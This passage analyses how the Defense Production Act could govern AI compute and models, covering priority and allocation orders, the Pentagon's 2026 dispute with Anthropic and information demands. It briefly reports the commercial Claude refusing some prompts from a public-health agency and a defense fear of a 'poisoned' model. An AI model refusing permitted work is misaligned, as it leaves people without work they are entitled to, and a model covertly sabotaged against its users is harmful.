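The Commerce rules define "services" to include work needed to deliver or use an industrial resource, which very likely covers renting out accelerators. Bullock and colleagues report that James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has suggested using the priority power to secure government access to cloud computing in a crisis.

A customer who reserves capacity has a contractual promise but does not own the accelerators, so a rated order would take precedence over the reservation. It is less clear whether the government could interrupt a job that is already running. Commerce wrote its rules with factories in mind, and they describe diverting goods before delivery, not taking them back afterward. But a cloud company performs its contract hour by hour, and section 101(a) gives a rated order priority over "performance under any other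 contract," so the government could probably interrupt the job.

The agency would have a much weaker case if the customer owned the servers and leased only building space and power, because the data center's owner cannot hand over a customer's servers. The agency would have to place its order with the customer, which might be able to refuse because it had never rented the servers out.

The Commerce rules may also leave a gap in network access, because they do not apply to communications services covered by a separate 2012 executive order on emergency communications. An agency could therefore have priority for the accelerators but need another authority to get priority for the connection to them.

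### Priority access to a model

Labs sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. When demand is high, a lab may limit how many requests each customer can send. A rated order could put an agency's requests ahead of everyone else's. Rozenshtein considers this power well established, because the government would get the same product as other customers, only sooner.

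The agency would need to specify a volume and a date, such as a billion tokens (fragments of text) a day for 30 days from March 1, and could not demand priority indefinitely. Alternatively, it could sign a standing contract and put a date on each order under it. If the lab did not have enough computing power, it would have to displace unrated customers or use the same rating to rent more.

A priority order is poorly suited to obtaining anything but the lab's ordinary service. The lab could refuse a buyer who rejected its regular terms of sale, which arguably include its rules on how customers may use the model. It could also refuse to provide a model it had built only for internal use and never sold. Commerce might try to override either refusal, but forcing a lab to change its terms or its model raises much harder legal questions.

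### A DX order for 20,000 accelerators

Consider a cloud provider with 100,000 accelerators, 90 percent of them committed. The Defense Department places a DX order for 20,000 accelerators for 60 days, starting in three weeks. The provider has 10,000 idle accelerators, so it has to find another 10,000.

Suppose that 5,000 of the committed accelerators are serving an earlier DX order and 15,000 are serving DO orders. A frontier lab has reserved 42,000, and other businesses have reserved 28,000, all under unrated contracts. The provider can fill every rated order by cutting only the unrated customers. The rules do not dictate how it should divide the loss among them. If it cut each one's allotment by a seventh, the accelerators would be distributed as follows:

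| Customer or use | Before the order | During the 60 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| New DX order | 0 | 20,000 |
| Earlier DX order | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| DO orders | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Frontier lab | 42,000 | 36,000 |
| Other businesses | 28,000 | 24,000 |
| Idle | 10,000 | 0 |

The provider could instead take all 10,000 accelerators from the lab, or start with customers whose contracts already allow interruptions. Training a large model requires many closely connected accelerators, so equal cuts cause more technical trouble, though they might seem fair.

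A DO order would have had the same effect here. The DX rating would matter only if the government asked for more than 80,000 accelerators, because the provider would then have to displace DO customers. Above 95,000, the provider would have to reject the requested date, because it could not displace the earlier DX order.

At an illustrative price of $3 per accelerator-hour, the department would pay $86.4 million. The lab would lose 8.64 million accelerator-hours, worth about $25.9 million at that price. If it had paid in advance, it would have a good argument for a refund, because returning money for an undelivered service is different from paying damages. But if replacement capacity cost $5 per accelerator-hour, the lab would spend an extra $17.3 million. Ordinarily, it could try to recover that amount from the provider for breach of contract, but the DPA's liability shield would block the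 claim. The shield might also cover the service credits that cloud companies promise customers for downtime, depending on whether a court considered them penalties.

The shield covers only losses that result from compliance. If the provider cut the lab's allocation by 8,000 accelerators instead of 6,000 and sold the extra 2,000 to a customer willing to pay more, the lab could sue over those 2,000.

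The lab would also struggle to get compensation from the government. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court rejected a claim by a company that had lost a valuable steel contract because the government requisitioned its supplier's entire output during World War I. The Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it, so the Constitution did not require compensation. The lab could ask Commerce for a hardship exception, but relief might not come in time to save a training run.

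A rated contract of its own would protect the lab better. If the lab were running a cyber-defense model for the Department of Homeland Security under a DO order, it could put the same rating on its order for the computing power that work needed. The provider would then have to take the 10,000 accelerators from unrated work first, including the rest of the lab's training.

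## Allocation orders: deciding who gets chips and cloud capacity

A priority order changes the sequence in which a supplier serves its customers, while an allocation order lets the government decide how much each customer gets. When the cloud provider in the last example had to find 10,000 accelerators for the Defense Department, it chose which unrated customers to cut. Under an allocation order, the government could make that choice, and might leave a hospital network with its full amount, a frontier lab with half and an advertising company with nothing. A rated order is a purchase, but an allocation order can limit how much private companies may have without the government buying anything.

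The second half of section 101(a) of the DPA lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities in any way, and on any conditions, that the president thinks necessary or appropriate for the national defense. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, Baker (2021) calls this language "broad, if not breathtaking."

### Set-asides, directives and allotments

The Commerce Department handles allocation for chips and cloud services. Its current rules, published in the eCFR as *Allocation Actions*, provide for three types of order.

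A **set-aside** requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders that have not arrived yet. If Commerce expected a wave of cyberattacks on power companies, it could tell each large cloud company to keep 5 percent of its accelerators free for a month. Customers who would normally rent those chips would go without them, even if the attacks never came.

A **directive** requires a company to do something or to stop doing it. For example, Commerce could direct a memory manufacturer with an American plant to make fewer chips for AI accelerators and more of the ordinary kind used in medical monitors.

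An **allotment** sets the maximum quantity of something for a specific use. For example, Commerce could allot a lab's cyber-defense project up to 10,000 accelerators for 90 days. The rule describes the quantity as "authorized for a specific use to promote the national defense," which is ambiguous. If the use itself must promote the national defense, allotments can cover only defense-related work. If only the cap must promote it, Commerce could limit any use, including the training of a commercial model.

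Companies have fewer grounds to refuse an allocation order than a rated order. A lab that keeps all its accelerators for its own use might be able to refuse a rated order, but the allocation rules contain no such exception. A company that cannot fully comply must tell Commerce immediately and comply as far as it can in the meantime. It also cannot charge more because of the order.

Under the rules, Commerce can allocate only when priority orders would not meet defense needs, or would cause "a severe and prolonged disruption" in supplies for the normal economy. It cannot ration goods at the retail level. Before acting, it must write a plan that covers the quantities involved and the likely effect on the civilian market, and each order must have start and end dates.

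Commerce must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers. Suppose the government needs 60,000 accelerators, and three cloud companies have 500,000, 300,000 and 200,000. A rated order could take all 60,000 from the smallest company, which would lose 30 percent of its capacity. An allocation order could instead take 6 percent from each company, or 30,000, 18,000 and 12,000 accelerators.

### When the president must find scarcity

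Under Section 101(b), the president can use these powers to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The president must also find that defense needs "cannot otherwise be met" without disrupting normal civilian distribution enough to cause "appreciable hardship."

The second finding is that supplying the armed forces by other means would hurt civilian buyers so much that the government should control how the market divides what is left. It does not require showing that the armed forces would otherwise go without. Under the Commerce rules, the secretary makes both findings in writing and the president must approve them.

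The statute's text requires the findings only for controlling general distribution, although the Congressional Research Service describes them as a condition for using Title I at all. An agency that buys 500 servers with a rated order does not control the general distribution of servers. The Defense Department could hardly have placed 300,000 rated orders a year if each had required a presidential finding. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) also treats narrower allocations as outside section 101(b), though Commerce's last-resort policy still applies to them.

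The limit in section 101(b) may not cover cloud computing, because it mentions only "material." When Congress gave the section its present form in 1953, the allocation power did not mention services either. The 1991 act that added services to that power also rewrote the limits on a separate energy power to cover "materials, services, and facilities," according to the U.S. Code, but it did not change section 101(b). Courts often treat such a difference as deliberate, so a president could argue that allocating the country's cloud capacity requires no scarcity finding.

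The DPA's definition of "materials" includes services ancillary to the use of a product, and a cloud customer could reasonably argue that renting out time on an accelerator is one. The government could answer that computing time is the main thing the customer buys, so it is not ancillary.

Past practice supports making the findings anyway. When the Bureau of Industry and Security paraphrased section 101(b) in 2014, it added "or service" in brackets, although section 101(b) says only "material." President Trump's March 2020 order on medical supplies made the findings for "health and medical resources" and extended the resulting controls to "applicable services." A careful administration would probably do the same for cloud capacity, because making the findings takes little effort and would remove one ground for a lawsuit.

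| Order | Does it need the section 101(b) findings? |
|---|---|
| One chip company sets aside 5 percent of its output for rated orders | Probably not, because the company still sells the rest as it likes |
| Every US seller of accelerators divides them among customers by a government formula | Yes |
| Every large cloud company divides computing time by a government formula | Unsettled, because computing time is a service |

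The energy power, section 101(c), lets the president allocate materials, equipment and services to "maximize domestic energy supplies," but requires separate findings of scarcity and need. It could matter for AI because data centers and utilities compete for the same electrical transformers. The president could more easily use it to send a transformer to a power plant than to a data center, since a data center consumes energy.

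Section 101(c) would also outlast the rest of Title I if the DPA lapsed. A 1975 law would preserve it, apparently in its original form, which covered materials and equipment but not services. The administration was still announcing DPA money for pipelines and power lines in October 2026, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), but Congress has lately extended the act for short periods.

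### From copper to face masks

During the Korean War, as Rozenshtein notes, the government rationed aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. The 1953 amendment ended such controls over the civilian market, except where the president made the findings required by section 101(b).

Baker found that the executive branch appeared not to have used the allocation power since the Korean War, except to designate civilian aircraft for military use in a crisis. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported in 2014 that it had taken no allocation action "in decades." Baker suggests that presidents may hesitate to use the power because its language is so broad. He expects that a company might resist an allocation order by arguing that the power had lapsed through disuse. That argument looks weak, since by his count Congress had renewed the DPA 53 times.

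However, the government had used the power a year before Baker wrote. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued a temporary rule, *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources*, which it expressly called an "allocation order." The rule barred companies from exporting five types of protective equipment, including N95 masks and surgical gloves, without FEMA's approval. Customs officers held each shipment while FEMA decided whether to return it for domestic use, buy it with a rated order, or allow the export.

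FEMA's rule relied on the president's section 101(b) findings. In an April 3 memorandum, the White House (2020) also noted that the health secretary had designated 15 categories of medical supplies as scarce or vulnerable to hoarding. FEMA exempted American manufacturers that had exported continuously under agreements made before 2020, if they had sold at least 80 percent of their domestic output of the item in the United States over the previous year.

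A similar order could keep accelerators in the country during a shortage, although export controls would usually be simpler. The FEMA rule is more useful as evidence that a modern administration will use allocation to forbid private sales.

Governments can sometimes get the effect of an allocation without ordering one. The Biden administration used priority orders to steer materials to vaccine manufacturers, which Baker describes as "soft" allocation. An agency could do the same with compute by rating the orders of every company it wanted to favor, if each was working on an approved defense program.

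### Testing the findings on the memory shortage

AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes how AI companies' demand for high-bandwidth memory has created shortages across industries. *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter, 2026) reports that DRAM prices have surged. The shortage continued into November, when *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Williams, 2026) discussed whether American companies should turn to Chinese suppliers.

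Industries affected by the memory chip shortage disagree about what the government should do. In June, a coalition asked the Trump administration for urgent action. *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action* (Uko, 2026) reports that the shortage could raise prices for cars, medical equipment and telecommunications. The chip industry group SEMI replied that intervention would make the shortage worse (Constantin, 2026, *Chip industry warns US against memory market meddling*). SEMI's members include the three largest memory manufacturers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The group suggested tax deductions on consumer electronics instead (Morales, 2026, *SK hynix, Samsung, Micron among semiconductor industry group lobbying against government intervention*).

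A president could easily make the first finding. Memory is scarce, and weapons, communications networks and hospitals all depend on it.

The second finding is harder to make, because the military probably needs only a small share of the memory that Americans buy. Suppose buyers want 100 units of ordinary DRAM a month and can get only 80. If the military uses rated orders to get the 2 units it needs, everyone else gets 78 of the 98 they want, which is just under 80 percent and almost exactly the share they would have had without those orders. The defense orders add very little to the real hardship the shortage already causes, so the finding would be hard to justify on these numbers.

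The result could change if the president also gave priority to orders for critical infrastructure. Suppose hospitals, telephone networks and utilities need another 25 units. The remaining buyers would then get 53 of the 73 units they want, or about 73 percent. A president could more plausibly call that a significant dislocation and divide the supply directly. But the DPA covers "critical infrastructure protection and restoration," and a hospital's routine purchase of new monitors may not qualify as either.

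A court would probably defer to the president on these questions. Trump made both findings for all the medical resources needed to respond to COVID-19 in one sentence, without citing any figures.

Even a lawful order might not help much, because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of their memory in South Korea, beyond the reach of the Commerce rules. An allocation order could divide the chips already in the United States and direct Micron's American plants, but it would not add to the total supply. SEMI's warning has some merit, since a foreign manufacturer that expected the US government to redirect its chips could sell more of them elsewhere.

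### Denying compute to a lab or capping training runs

Bullock and colleagues describe two ways the government could try to use allocation to keep compute away from a lab it feared was building a dangerous model. The Commerce Department could write licensing requirements and allocate chips only to companies that met them. It could also order companies that didn't meet them to put other work ahead of developing potentially dangerous models.

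The best textual argument that allocation orders can limit the size of training runs is the phrase "upon such conditions." If the president can decide who gets accelerators and on what conditions, one condition could be that nobody uses more than 50,000 of them in a single training run. The Commerce rules seem to support this, because they allow a directive to prohibit the use of selected materials, services or facilities. The purpose of such a limit might also qualify. Bullock and colleagues cite guidance from the interagency Defense Production Act Committee that the Title I powers can be used to protect against terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics, and a frontier model might contribute to any of these threats.

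The main objection, raised by critics of President Biden's 2023 AI order, is that the DPA concerns "production… not restriction." Bullock and colleagues reply that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as injection molding, and that the act's purpose is national security. That is a good defense of the reporting requirements the critics were attacking, but a weaker one of a cap on training, which would stop a lab from making its product at all.

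Allocation always restricts someone, such as a civilian manufacturer who could not get copper in 1951 or a mask exporter in 2020. But in both cases the government held back a scarce item so that someone else could use it for the national defense. If Commerce took 50,000 accelerators from a lab and left them idle, or let a video game company rent them, it would be banning an activity without meeting any defense need for computing power. The power to attach conditions to an allocation does not clearly include a power to ban.

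The Commerce Department could respond to a cyberattack by ordering every cloud company to give teams defending the power grid a fifth of the accelerators it rents out for training. This would slow every lab that rents its compute, but the order would probably survive a legal challenge because it is an ordinary allocation.

In the second, Commerce caps all training runs for six months because it fears that the next models could help someone make a biological weapon. The cap would conflict with Commerce's own rule that allocation is for shortages. The president could try to get around the rule with an executive order, but would then have to persuade a court that the statute itself allows the cap. Challengers would probably invoke the major questions doctrine.

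The government would do better to link the cap to a real shortage, such as the one in memory chips, and say that large training runs were using up supplies that hospitals and the military needed. That argument could work even if officials mainly wanted to slow AI down, though judges sometimes question whether a stated reason is the real one. In 2019, the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived.

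In the third order, Commerce forbids cloud companies from serving one named lab. This order is the hardest to defend, because the government would have to explain why the national defense required taking compute from that lab but not from its competitors. If the lab had recently criticized the administration, it could argue that the order was retaliation that violated the First Amendment. Baker expects free-speech and Fifth Amendment challenges to any ambitious use of the DPA on AI.

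Bullock and colleagues doubt that the government would use Title I to restrict AI development. But they overlooked the FEMA rule when they wrote that no administration had used the allocation power since the Cold War.

A lab that rents its compute would have difficulty challenging an allocation order even if the law was on its side. The order would go to its cloud provider, which would have little reason to fight it because the DPA protects the provider from liability to customers for complying. The lab would have to bring its own lawsuit, and a 60-day order could expire before a court decided the case.

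## Ordering an AI company to supply or change a model

Priority and allocation orders mostly determine who gets a product first and how much of it. It is less clear whether the government can make a company supply a model on terms the company rejects, or train a different one. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, raised this question in February 2026 when it threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It never issued a Title I order and instead excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, so courts have ruled on the exclusion but not on the DPA.

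### The two restrictions

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later supplied dedicated national security models called Claude Gov, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial policy. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

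In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic that it wanted to use Claude "for all lawful uses," according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this general policy on January 9, 2026, with a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

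Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be so grave. Better models might eventually resolve his objection about weapons, but they would strengthen the one about surveillance.

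The department's main reason was that the military, not a vendor, should decide how to use a lawful tool. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A commander in the middle of an operation would have little time for such a call. Michael was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

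In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) defends the department on similar grounds. He argues that the military faces too much uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. But he accepts that a company may decline the government's business, a choice that an order under the DPA would take away.

### From ultimatum to ban

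Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or he might invoke the DPA to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

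On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that depended on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) observed in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that Amazon and Google, which provide Anthropic's cloud computing, are major Pentagon contractors. Read literally, Hegseth's statement would have cut off the compute Anthropic needs to operate.

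The switch was awkward for the government, because a DPA order implies that the country needs a product, while a supply-chain designation implies that the product is dangerous. Endrias and Rozenshtein argue that officials could not credibly hold both positions in the same week. A military can badly want a tool and still worry about depending on its maker, so the positions are not quite contradictory. But if that was the worry, a DPA order would have deepened the dependence.

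### What the courts have ruled

The department relied on two procurement statutes with separate routes for judicial review, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. One of the statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that a company openly insisting on contract terms posed no such risk. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for his order to contractors.

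The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals reached a different result under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, upholding the department's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one on September 25. The 2018 definition is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the manipulation need not have a bad motive. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote "kill switch." The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use the same version forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" alongside neighboring words such as "sabotage" to mean deliberately deceptive acts.

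As of December 2026, the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force at the Defense Department. Lin's ruling sets aside the other designation and the order to contractors, and it entitles Anthropic to an injunction against most of the agencies that carried out Trump's ban. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the panel had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). He noted that the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

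Neither court had to decide what the DPA allows. That depends on what the government demands, and Hegseth could have meant several things by his threat.

### The same model, sooner

The government can almost certainly use an ordinary rated order to demand the service Anthropic already sells, ahead of other customers and on the usual terms. Such an order would not have helped Hegseth, because the department already had Claude on its systems and was objecting to the terms.

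### The same model without usage restrictions

Suppose Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without the two restrictions. The government's argument would have gone roughly like this:

1. Section 101(a) of the DPA lets the president require any capable company to accept and perform a contract that promotes the national defense.
2. Anthropic already supplies Claude to the department.
3. Removing two contract terms leaves the model unchanged, so the order asks for a service that Anthropic already performs.
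4. Anthropic must therefore accept the order.

Most of the disagreement is about the third step, where the evidence in the California case helps the government. The district court found that the restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department was using the model. An order would change only the department's promises, and the same model would keep running on the same servers.

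Anthropic would reply that its restrictions are part of what it sells, and that it offers Claude to no one without them. Whether that is convincing depends on whether removing a restriction changes the product. A landlord who has to drop a no-pets clause is still renting out the same apartment, while an insurer who has to drop its exclusions is selling a different policy. The restriction on autonomous weapons is closer to the insurance case, because Anthropic was declining to vouch for Claude in a use it thought Claude unfit for.

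The Commerce Department's rules, at 15 CFR 700.13(c), give Anthropic two possible grounds for rejecting the order. It could say that the buyer would not meet its "regularly established terms of sale," or that the company does not perform the service requested. Both restrictions had been in Anthropic's policy for this customer from the start, which suggests that they were regular terms. But Anthropic had relaxed many other terms for it, and the government could argue that a policy negotiated with each buyer is not "regularly established."

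Commerce can override both grounds, so the Pentagon would need its cooperation. The two departments may not agree about Anthropic. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the official reaffirmed the company's exclusion in September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The government could also use the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate. One condition could be that the supplier imposes no limits on lawful use. Rozenshtein thinks this broad wording arguably favors the government, although he cites Charlie Bullock's view that neither side has a "slam dunk."

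The weakness in this argument is the word "allocate." Commerce's rules treat allocation as a remedy for shortages, and the department had no shortage of Claude. The government could argue that priority orders had failed when Anthropic refused, but a disagreement over contract terms is not a shortage. A court might still accept the argument based on the statute's text alone, and would be more likely to if the president issued the order himself, without relying on Commerce's rules.

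Hegseth also told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. This would make it harder to call an order necessary, but the DPA requires only that the president deem it "necessary or appropriate," so his statement would probably matter more to the public than to a judge.

### A retrained model

Removing contract terms does not change how a model responds. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. A military user might encounter similar refusals from a model it could legally use for any purpose. The government might then demand that the company retrain the model to stop refusing.

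The argument for compelled retraining relies on the DPA's definition of "services," which includes the development of a critical technology item:

1. The president can require a capable company to accept a contract for services that promote the national defense.
2. A frontier model is a critical technology item.
3. Retraining a model is a form of development, and is therefore a service.
4. Anthropic is capable of retraining Claude, so the president can require it to do so.

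Even if a court accepted the first three steps, the conclusion would not clearly follow, because defining what counts as a service does not establish that a company must perform one it has never offered. James Baker reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have read the DPA as letting the government require products a company doesn't ordinarily make. In his view, Congress should have granted that power clearly if it meant to, and it did not do so.

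The evidence in California suggests that a retrained model is a new product, because Anthropic cannot update Claude like conventional software and has to train a replacement to change it. But every routine upgrade also requires training a replacement, and Anthropic had already supplied dedicated models for national security users, so the government could argue that adapting models for the military is one of the services Anthropic performs. Anthropic could answer that a company that has built some custom products has not agreed to build every other one a customer might want. Anthropic's argument seems better when the new model would have to do things the company has refused to support.

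An order to retrain would also be difficult to enforce. The government would have to specify which behaviors should change and by what date, then test whether they had. The department told the court in California that it feared Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" model. Making unwilling engineers train a new one would not reduce that risk, and the engineers could resign.

### The major questions objection

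A company resisting an order to drop restrictions or retrain a model would probably invoke the major questions doctrine. It would argue that a power to dictate the terms and design of AI models is too important for a court to infer from general words about contracts and services. The lack of any precedent would help the company, as it helped the challengers in the 2026 tariff case.

The government can reasonably reply that Congress wrote the DPA to direct private industry, so it authorized some compulsion, and that an order to one company about one contract has a much smaller effect than tariffs on imports from most of the world. A court might still look beyond the single order, because a president who could rewrite Anthropic's terms could rewrite every other lab's. Rozenshtein concludes that the doctrine becomes a bigger problem for the government the further a demand departs from priority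 access to an existing product. An order to retrain a model is therefore the most vulnerable.

### The First Amendment objection

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on social media, the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression. An AI company could argue by analogy that it makes editorial choices when it trains a model to refuse certain requests. On this view, an order to remove the refusals would force the company to express values it rejects.

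Courts have not settled whether training a model is expression, and several justices in *Moody* were skeptical about how far the principle extends. The government could also argue that a model answering officers on a classified network is not speaking to the public for its maker. That argument is strongest when the model produces practical output, such as a list of targets, and weaker when it gives opinions. The First Amendment objection also has little force against an order that only removes usage restrictions, because the model's answers would stay the same.

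A company could also claim that the government issued the order to punish it for its public statements. A court could accept this claim without treating training as speech. Lin accepted it in the Anthropic case, relying partly on a post in which Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company." The D.C. Circuit rejected it in the challenge to the exclusion under the 2018 law, finding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. The outcome of a similar challenge to a DPA order could depend on what officials had posted online.

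### The comparison with Apple

The nearest precedent for compelled retraining is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. Both demands would require a company to create something that defeats a protection it chose to build. A federal magistrate judge in New York refused one of the FBI's requests, concluding that the government was asking for authority that "Congress chose not to confer." In the best-known case, the FBI got into a phone from the San Bernardino attack with outside help and withdrew its request, so no appeals court settled the question.

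The FBI's dispute with Apple helps AI companies less than it first appears to, because the FBI relied on the All Writs Act. That law lets courts issue orders to fill procedural gaps but gives the government no independent power to compel production. The Defense Production Act (DPA) does grant that power, so the government would have a stronger position under it. The Apple dispute is better evidence of judges' reluctance to make a company work against its own product than of what the DPA permits.

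### Why a threat can work without an order

With the law this uncertain, an official might prefer threatening an order to issuing one. Baker has observed that a potential power alone can give the government enough leverage to get what it wants through consultation. A threatened company has to weigh a contract term against possible criminal penalties, legal costs and the loss of a large customer. It also has to consider its competitors. Rozenshtein notes that by the time of Hegseth's ultimatum, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work as well.

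A threat is also hard to challenge in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges generally review an agency's final decision, and an official who says he might use the DPA has not made one. A company could argue that the threat itself was an attempt to suppress its speech, but it would need evidence of that motive.

The threat did not sway Anthropic, and it later hurt the government. Lin noted that a DPA order would have treated the company as essential to national security, and she took this as evidence that officials did not really believe it was a saboteur. She also noted that Michael emailed Amodei on March 4, a day after the formal designation, to say that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

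Since the D.C. Circuit's ruling, exclusion has become a more credible threat than the DPA. Exclusion does not require the government to show that it can force a company to work, and a court has upheld its use against an American lab. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

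But excluding a company cannot give the government a model that the company won't supply. If only one lab had a model that could stop a major cyberattack, excluding that lab would be self-defeating, and the government's obvious threat would again be to use the DPA.

### What a company could do on receiving an order

The company would first need to determine whether it had received a rated order or an allocation order, because it would have more grounds for rejecting a rated order. If Commerce overrode a rejection, the company could comply under protest and seek a temporary restraining order, which is what Rozenshtein expects.

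Anthropic's cases give some idea of how quickly courts might act. Lin issued her first injunction 17 days after the company sued. The D.C. Circuit took four weeks to consider an emergency request to suspend the exclusion, then denied it on April 8. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that a single company's financial losses mattered less than judicial interference with military technology "during an active military conflict." Judges might be just as reluctant to suspend a DPA order in wartime.

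Even a few weeks could matter a great deal if the order removed usage restrictions. The department could start using the model for surveillance at once, and a later victory for the company would not undo it. Complying under protest would preserve the company's legal claims but not the restrictions. A company that considered a use intolerable might therefore refuse and accept the risk of prosecution.

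An order to retrain would leave more time for a court challenge, because the company would have to train and test a new model before delivering it. It would still need to win before delivery, because Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once it is running on the department's systems. After delivery, the company would have to rely on a court to make the government stop using the retrained model.

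## Demanding information and permitting agreements between AI companies

An agency needs to know what a lab has built before ordering it to supply or change a model. In Title VII of the DPA, Section 705 lets the government demand that information, and Section 708 lets competitors make government-approved agreements that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. Both provisions burden a company less than compulsion under Title I and would probably be easier to defend in court.

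### What officials can demand

Section 705 of the DPA lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the act. According to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, officials can require reports, take sworn testimony, and inspect a company's records, premises and property.

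The Commerce Department normally uses the power for surveys called industrial base assessments, in which companies in a sector must answer questions about their capabilities and supply chains. Congress expressly endorsed such studies in 2003. Bullock and colleagues note that Commerce surveyed the information and communications technology industry in a 2022 assessment but last assessed the AI sector in 1994.

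Officials must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they begin, and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a district court to enforce it. Willful refusal is also a crime, with the same maximum penalty as disobeying a priority order. H.R. 7688, the pending House bill, would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would also restrict the use of this authority to obtain sensitive personal information, which could limit officials' access to a lab's records of its users' conversations.

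If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose the information unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. The section does not expressly stop Commerce from sharing a lab's report with another agency, such as the Defense Department. Until 1992 it banned such sharing for one set of old price-control records, so Congress could have written a similar ban for other information.

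The government probably could not use section 705 to take a lab's model weights. Weights are information in the ordinary sense, but whoever has them has the product, and section 705 doesn't provide for payment. The lab could argue that the government should buy the model instead. It could also seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. Officials could much more easily justify asking how the lab protects its weights.

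### The reporting duty of 2023–2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, took section 705 well beyond industry surveys. It told Commerce to collect reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models," meaning powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. The companies had to report on:

- their training runs and how they protected them;
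- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them; and
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something harmful.

Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

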